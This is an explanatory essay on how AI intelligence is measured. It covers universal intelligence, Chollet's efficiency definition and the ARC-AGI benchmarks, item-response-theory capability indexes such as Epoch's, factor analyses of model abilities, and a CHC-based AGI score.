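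Legg and Hutter think understanding and consciousness matter only if they affect performance. Even a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They also leave out the computing power an agent uses, arguing that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time would let absurdly slow methods count as intelligent, so the test they recommend takes speed into account.

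### Recent uses

Several recent papers have taken up these ideas, mostly as theory. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts definitions based on adapting to different environments among those closest to a consensus. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the mathematics behind AIXI in a framework for agents that learn alongside one another. The framework could eventually help address the lack of social interaction that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues complained about.

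*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies agents that are part of a simulated environment. Because that environment can run any program, it can serve as the reference machine. This makes the choice of reference machine less arbitrary for an agent in a known simulation, but it doesn't determine which simulation to use when comparing two commercial AI models. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) treats universal intelligence as a theoretical upper limit and argues that the critical decision is what kind of environments to train agents in, and that this decision gets too little discussion.

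The most practical application is in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy a system needs for a given amount of intelligence. It starts with Υ, calls it "practically uncomputable", and replaces it with I(π) = Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(π), where Pᵢ is the system's performance on task i and wᵢ is that task's weight. Anyone can calculate this sum for a finite list of tasks, but it is essentially the usual formula for a benchmark score, and someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

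## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, accepted that someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, but objected that existing tests measured only how skilled a system was, not what it had needed to acquire that skill. Developers can produce skill at almost any task they know about in advance by programming in the solution or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it meets along with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

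OpenAI Five, for instance, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the test went beyond that practice. In this scheme, an intelligent system studies examples of a task and writes a program to perform it. The program is skilled but not intelligent, just as a program that an engineer writes to solve IQ tests doesn't have the engineer's intelligence.

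The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. If we call the shortest program that does a task well enough the "solution", the main quantities are:

- Priors, P: the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts.
- Experience, E: the relevant new information that practice offers the system, divided by the length of the solution. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up.
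- Generalisation difficulty, GD: the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

The system's score on one task is then:

ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E), summed over all courses of practice C that lead to a good enough program

Here θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value the tester places on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of that course of practice. The system's intelligence is its average score over all tasks in the scope.

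Suppose a solution is 100 bits long and three systems reach the same skill. For simplicity, let ω and θ be 1 and give each system only one possible course of practice.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, a slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C, mostly preprogrammed | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

A and B both start with 20 of the 100 bits. A learns the other 80 the first time it encounters them, while B has to repeat much of the material and so uses 180 bits of experience. C's developer programmed in 90 bits, which left at most 10 for C to learn. All three would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

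As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these numbers for a real task, and they depend on the choice of programming language. That choice matters most when solutions are short, as they probably are for simple puzzles. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a system starts afresh on each task, which leaves out continual learning.

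### Whether the frame has to be human

No human score appears in the formula. Chollet nevertheless concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and explicitly rejects the universal scales of Legg and Hutter and of universal psychometrics. The argument is roughly:

1. A measure of intelligence needs a scope of tasks.
2. Tasks relevant to people are the only scope that researchers can currently describe and test.
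3. So researchers should benchmark progress against human intelligence.

Chollet's case for needing a scope starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. This applies to human intelligence too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They can fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but would not let them survive on Venus.

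Legg and Hutter had already avoided this theorem by giving simpler environments more weight, and Chollet concedes that problems in our universe aren't evenly distributed either. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal scale. But Leike and Hutter's rigged programming languages support Chollet's more modest point that someone has to decide which tasks matter.

Hernández-Orallo's work is evidence against the claim that only human tasks are testable. The C-test's letter sequences have a calculated difficulty, and Legg and Veness generated environments from random programs, so researchers can clearly describe and run tasks that nobody chose for their relevance to people. It's much harder to know whether the results mean anything, and even Hernández-Orallo accepts that finding out requires a comparison with people or animals.

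Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A kitchen scale is for weighing food that people eat, but the gram isn't defined in terms of people. Testers could choose tasks because they matter to people and still measure how much information a system needs to learn them. Chollet's argument is a good reason to use people as the source of the tasks, but a much weaker reason to use them as the target or the unit.

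### From grid puzzles to games without rules

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the second grid completes a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three tries. There are 1,000 tasks, all different, and Chollet kept 200 private.

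The tasks are meant to require only "core knowledge", which psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and basic geometry. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and machines without much training on text.

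*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people on the 800 public tasks. People averaged about 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the harder evaluation tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the first version's format but required several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and the organisers kept only the tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts.

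*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

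The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, paid 486 members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. This is the basis for its statement that people can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person would not complete them all.

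### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 is the first version to score efficiency directly. On each level an agent completes, its score is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks only the people who completed the level, from fewest actions to most, and uses the middle person's count, or the third best if there were four. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action for people or machines.

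Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%, for completing four of the five levels. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15.

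Commenters in lairv's discussion thread *ARC-AGI-3* relayed several objections when the test came out: the human testers had signed up to solve puzzles, the baseline was the second-best person instead of an average one, and squaring made machines look worse. The April version of the technical report uses the median performer, which partly addresses the objection to the baseline. Squaring can't explain the launch scores, which were all 0.5% or less, because the models were failing almost everything. An agent that completed only the tutorial of every five-level game as efficiently as the baseline would have scored 6.7%.

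### How quickly the scores rose

The best score in the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, was about 20%. The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, thanks to test-time training, in which a system trains further on the puzzles during the test. OpenAI's o3 then did much better by reasoning at length before answering.

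*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per task. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about six months. When it launched in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a near-perfect score, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results from 4 December:

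| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The developers' systems preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described this difference in July. In one game where no model on the leaderboard got past the first level, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

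The higher scores are probably the better guide to what these models can do. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by making them forget their thoughts after every move, and keeping one's reasoning isn't specific to ARC. High scores are a less reliable guide when they come from software written for particular games. With a harness (the software around a model) from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another that the harness's designers had not seen. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% alone, reached 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system, though under different test conditions.

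The September results cost $26,098 in the standard set-up, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and $18,817 with OpenAI's memory system, or about $342 per game. The human testers, who tried about nine games in a session, cost roughly $13 to $21 per game. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra cost less when told to think harder. At medium effort it cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%, because it needed more moves to finish the games.

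### Scoring the games without human data

ARC-AGI-3 uses human learning efficiency as its target because ARC Prize defines AGI as matching it. The benchmark measures a system's efficiency relative to the number of actions people take. People also designed the games around human core knowledge and tested them on other people. However, the efficiency ratio could use a baseline other than human performance.

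The foundation already records an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest actions anyone needs to finish a level once they know how the game works. Replacing h with this number would remove people from the unit. It would also change which agents look best. Suppose two agents play two levels, which count equally:

| Actions on each level | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal playthrough | 10 | 10 |
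| Human baseline | 40 | 12 |
| Agent A | 40 | 20 |
| Agent B | 80 | 12 |

A scores 68% and B scores 63% with the human baseline, but A scores 16% and B scores 36% with the optimal playthrough. People needed a lot of exploration to understand level 1, so the human baseline allows for agents exploring there too, whereas the optimal playthrough assumes a player who already knows the rules.

A fairer standard might be the number of actions an ideal learner would need when first playing a game. But that number depends on what the learner assumes about games in general, which brings back the problem of choosing a language for universal intelligence. A simpler option is to publish one AI agent and use its action counts as a permanent baseline. This baseline would be arbitrary, but no more so than one based on ten people in San Francisco, and anyone could rerun the agent.

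Some of the foundation's other checks already work without people. It rejects any level after the tutorial that random play wins more than once in 10,000 attempts. It also treats two games as too similar if a single program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Cost is another measure of efficiency that needs no human data. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, though falling computing prices make costs hard to compare across years.

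The benchmark could run without human reference data, but people would still create its games. Its designers would probably also want people to try the games first, because it would be hard to tell any other way whether a game is unclear or merely difficult for machines.

### What a high score shows

The way systems beat each version of ARC-AGI makes it hard to accept ARC Prize's claim that it is "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It outscored many large language models on the public evaluation tasks, but it can only do ARC puzzles. It got 7% on ARC-AGI-2, though Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch has since reached 35.69%. These models resemble the program that passed IQ tests,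 except that they learned their methods from examples.

Large models may have had a different advantage. The first two versions of ARC used similar tasks in their public and private sets, and a computer can check the answers. A developer can therefore have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It cites the fact that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours without being given the mapping. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but the public tasks are widely available online, so it is weak evidence of training on millions of imitations.

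For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different. It also tests the leading models itself, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developers' own figures. These changes make the recent scores much better evidence, particularly for general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Systems built for the competition are harder to interpret. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs an open model on modest hardware and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to many choices of design and training, so they partly reflect the designer's intelligence, as Chollet would expect.

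The scores also measure only part of Chollet's definition. Counting actions captures something like experience, but nothing in the score accounts for priors. A language model has been trained on more text than any person could read, including a great deal about games and puzzles. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. By that rule, they should not use this test on any of the leading models. A high score shows that a model can quickly learn the rules of a small artificial world, but not how much of that ability came from its training.

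The three versions also do not form a single scale. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each version starts with low scores by design, and a score of 0.5% in March 2026 did not mean that AI was 0.5% of the way to AGI. Chollet recommended that a benchmark establish how well its scores predict success at real tasks. The foundation's main evidence that ARC-AGI scores do this is that they rose as reasoning models and useful coding agents appeared. This is encouraging, but scores on many other benchmarks rose over the same period.

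ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is supposed to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

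## One ability scale computed from many benchmarks

A saturated benchmark and its replacement do not form a single scale, and neither do the three versions of ARC-AGI. Few researchers run old models on the new test, so each benchmark records only a short period of progress. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams, and the statistical method they use to solve it also works for machines. It can put hundreds of models on one scale without using any human scores.

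### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability C has a σ(C − D) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty D, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

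The Rasch model is unusual in that an easy question and a hard one give the same comparison between two students. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, C − D. If two students try the same question, their log-odds differ by (C₁ − D) − (C₂ − D) = C₁ − C₂, so the difficulty cancels out. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, explains that some researchers count a model as measurement only if it has this property. They prescribe the Rasch model and expect good tests to fit it, while others add parameters until the model describes the data they have.

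Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, added one parameter. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index (one number per model, estimated from many benchmarks) published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on each benchmark because many developers don't release anything more detailed.

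The slope reflects how much the questions in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go quickly from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a designer with a fixed number of questions has to choose between measuring a narrow range of ability precisely and a wide range roughly. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

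| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The table also shows a drawback of the extra parameter, which is that the two benchmarks can no longer be ranked by difficulty, because ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a weak model but easier for a strong one.

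### How overlapping tests connect models

Suppose three models have taken one or both of two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% |

X and Z were tested on different benchmarks, but Y was tested on both. For simplicity, we set both slopes to 1. Y's scores of 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one have log-odds of about 2 and −1, so Y is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units above the easy one. X's 50% on the easy benchmark has log-odds of 0, so X is level with it. Z's 73% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of about 1, so Z is 1 unit above it. If we set the easy benchmark at 0, the abilities are X = 0, Y = 2 and Z = 4.

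The formula now predicts the missing scores. X should get σ(0 − 3), or about 5%, on the hard benchmark, and Z should get σ(4 − 0), or about 98%, on the easy one. Anyone who still has access to the models can check these predictions by running the tests.

Calling the easy benchmark 0 was arbitrary. Adding 130 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, the same. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying every ability and difficulty by 5 doesn't change the predictions if we also divide the slopes by 5. Multiplying by 5 and then adding 130 gives X = 130, Y = 140 and Z = 150, with the benchmarks at 130 and 145. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

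In this example, X and Z can be compared only through Y, so an error in one of Y's scores distorts the comparison even if X's and Z's own scores are accurate. Suppose Y would have scored 73% on the easy benchmark, but leaked questions in its training data raised this to 88%. The hard benchmark should then be only 2 units above the easy one, and Z's lead over X should be 3 units, not 4.

A single inaccurate score matters much less when there is more data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and they dropped any model with three or fewer scores. But more data doesn't help if the errors go in the same direction, for instance if newer models were generally trained on more of the old benchmarks' questions.

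Estimates are also less reliable at the top of the scale. When nearly every model fails a benchmark, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch now leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and similar effects. Epoch also changed how it estimates uncertainty, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The new version produces a range of plausible abilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

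### The speed-up of 2024 and the scores of 2026

The formula doesn't include dates or computing power, so any trend over time must come from the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly rise is about half the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

Two straight lines fit the record scores over time better than one. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend. The best fit was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimated speed-ups were between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold.

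Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the 90% interval for the date of the bend, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The method may partly explain this mismatch, since it requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in the record, two connected lines could fit that jump only by bending before it happened.

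There are other reasons to be careful about the speed-up. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it still reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data they found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen. Epoch did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked. Progress on a version of WeirdML did not speed up in the same way, though Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The faster rise in the index is well supported, but it is much less clear whether AI improved faster at everything.

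The most recent estimate of the rate, based on data from 1 September 2026, divides the models by type instead of by date. Epoch AI found that the record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. These are some of the scores behind it:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
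| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 officially set a record, but its interval overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.5 Pro's. Small leads can also disappear when Epoch updates its data. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the figures Epoch used for the 2024 analysis, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point.

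In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Later that month Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. The trend from September had predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164.5 and 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the expected range. This one result is a reason to watch for another acceleration, but Claude Fable 5.2 could also be an unusually good model on an unchanged trend.

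### Indexes for one company or one subject

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which use the same approach on fewer benchmarks. They are useful because, as Epoch warns, a highly specialised model can score low on the main index even if it excels in its own field.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which METR used in assessing how fast the company's research is moving. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

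The main difference from Epoch's trend is therefore which companies' models are included. A trend for one company can speed up because the company is catching up, even if the best model in the world is improving at the same rate as before. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to real ability. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations because, although Epoch's code is public, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

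METR's index, the MCI, is specific to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November update. Epoch's index draws on 41 benchmarks that different people designed for different purposes. An index for AI research should be better at showing how much models can speed up that research, and worse at showing how general they are. Converting points on one index into points on another requires the two to share benchmarks, or at least models.

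### One ability or several

All these indexes assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. Researchers can test this by checking how scores on different benchmarks correlate. Suppose one hidden ability has correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three tests. If nothing else connects the tests, the first and second should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the first and third 0.63, and the second and third 0.56. If the first two instead have a correlation of 0.9, they must share something that the third lacks. Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of hidden abilities, or factors, that can account for all the correlations.

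The results depend partly on which models and tests are used. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In Desai and colleagues' data, a second ability added little.

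Ho and colleagues' single number accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. They had fitted their formula to these same scores, so it would probably have predicted new ones less well. The remaining errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The larger was general ability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

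These findings are more compatible than they look, because a general factor can be strong across all models but weak among the ones someone is choosing between. Suppose three old models score 10, 20 and 30 on programming and 30, 20 and 10 on vision, while three new ones score 70, 80 and 90 on programming and 90, 80 and 70 on vision. Across all six models the correlation is 0.86, which suggests one general ability. Within each generation it is −1, so the model that is best at programming is worst at vision. A single index summarizes reasonably well how the new models differ from the old, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the new ones.

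A correlation across models does not show why the scores go together. Developers tend to give their best models more computing power, more data and better training in every subject at once. This would make programming and vision scores rise together even if the two abilities had nothing in common inside the model. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, which fits both this explanation and the idea that larger models have more of some real general ability. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could train a model further on programming alone and see whether its other scores rise. The general factor is good evidence about models built in the usual way, but a developer could easily break the pattern by training a model on only one subject.

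Adding people makes a single scale harder to defend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes human baselines alongside the models' scores. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty is right for both. The post therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, using a multidimensional form of item response theory. The general formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b1 · C_m1 + α_b2 · C_m2 + α_b3 · C_m3 + α_b4 · C_m4 − D_b)

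A benchmark can depend heavily on one ability and hardly at all on another. The fact that people don't fit the scale matters even for comparing only machines, because a new design that differed from today's language models as much as people do would probably not fit it either.

All of these analyses use whole benchmarks, which may mix several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, analyzes individual questions to find out which abilities each benchmark measures. This could eventually show whether "reasoning" and "comprehension" are different abilities in models or only different names for tests.

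### What a point is worth

The unit of Epoch's index comes from two AI models, and no score on it requires matching human performance. People still influence the index because they write the benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that people decide the tasks, the data and the scoring before any automatic testing begins. Ho and colleagues say that their collection of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically valuable work.

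How questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the results. If someone splits one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method treats them as two benchmarks, which roughly doubles the weight of those questions. Estimating from individual questions would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide which questions to include. Universal intelligence set its weights with a formula that depended on the programming language, whereas the weights in Epoch's index depend on which tests people have found worth writing and running.

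Points have no meaning outside the scale, so a lead has to be converted back into benchmark scores to be interpreted. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. If GPT-6 Astra would score 50% on a benchmark, the formula gives Claude Fable 5.2 about 74% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 60% if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Ho and colleagues also found that scores on their scale predicted METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). This helps with interpretation, but time horizons are also test results, so they don't independently check what models can do at work.

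We also don't know whether 10 points are the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Suppose we replace each score with one that doubles every 10 points and adjust the formula to match. The formula will predict the same benchmark results, but a steady gain of 14 points a year will become a 2.6-fold increase each year, turning linear progress into exponential progress. A different conversion could straighten the 2024 bend. On the usual scale, one simple curve fits most benchmarks fairly well, which is a good practical reason to use it but not evidence that its points are equal amounts of ability.

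If benchmark data can only rank models, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests, the index can show that scores on these benchmarks rose faster, but not that progress accelerated in any other sense. The post also argues that the time horizon may not confirm the acceleration, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, and the same measurement flaw could make both trends appear to speed up. The claim that the data can only rank models seems too pessimistic about large differences, since models 40 points apart differ on almost every test anyone has given them. But it is a fair objection to treating 15.5 points a year as nearly twice as much progress as 8.3.

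The index has no maximum and no point marked AGI. Its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 174 isn't 87% of the way to 200. Someone could choose a set of benchmarks, decide what an AGI would score on each, and calculate the matching index value. That value would depend entirely on those choices, and a model could reach it while failing at abilities that none of the 41 benchmarks test.

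## Profiles of separate abilities

Two models can have the same index score even if one of them completely lacks an ability that the other has. A capability profile shows this difference by reporting a separate score for each ability. An average hides relatively little about people, because their abilities tend to go together, but machines' abilities are much more uneven, or "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% at storing long-term memories. An employer would probably care more about the 0% than the overall score, because the system would need to relearn the context of its work in every conversation.

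Each score in a profile needs a scale. Some profiles compare the system with people, either with a tested sample or with a description of what an educated adult can do. Others grade tasks by how demanding they are and report the highest level the system can handle for each kind of task.

### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has influenced almost all major clinical intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which test scores rise and fall together in people. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a detail.

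The resulting AGI score gives up to 10 percentage points for each of ten domains:

| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
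| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

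Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's attempts. In memory retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts).

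The sample questions that Hendrycks and colleagues provide for general knowledge range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. They are examples rather than a fixed test, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Memorised answers are less useful under this approach because a grader can rephrase a question or write a new one. But two graders may give the same model different scores, and a difference between scores from 2025 and 2027 could come partly from the graders.

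The AGI score takes its target and its tasks from people, but it gives points for completing a list of tasks and does not compare the system with a sample of people. A score of 100% requires mastery of the whole list, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is more than having a college degree. An educated adult who has forgotten calculus would lose 2 points, so many of the people the definition refers to would presumably not count as fully general by this score.

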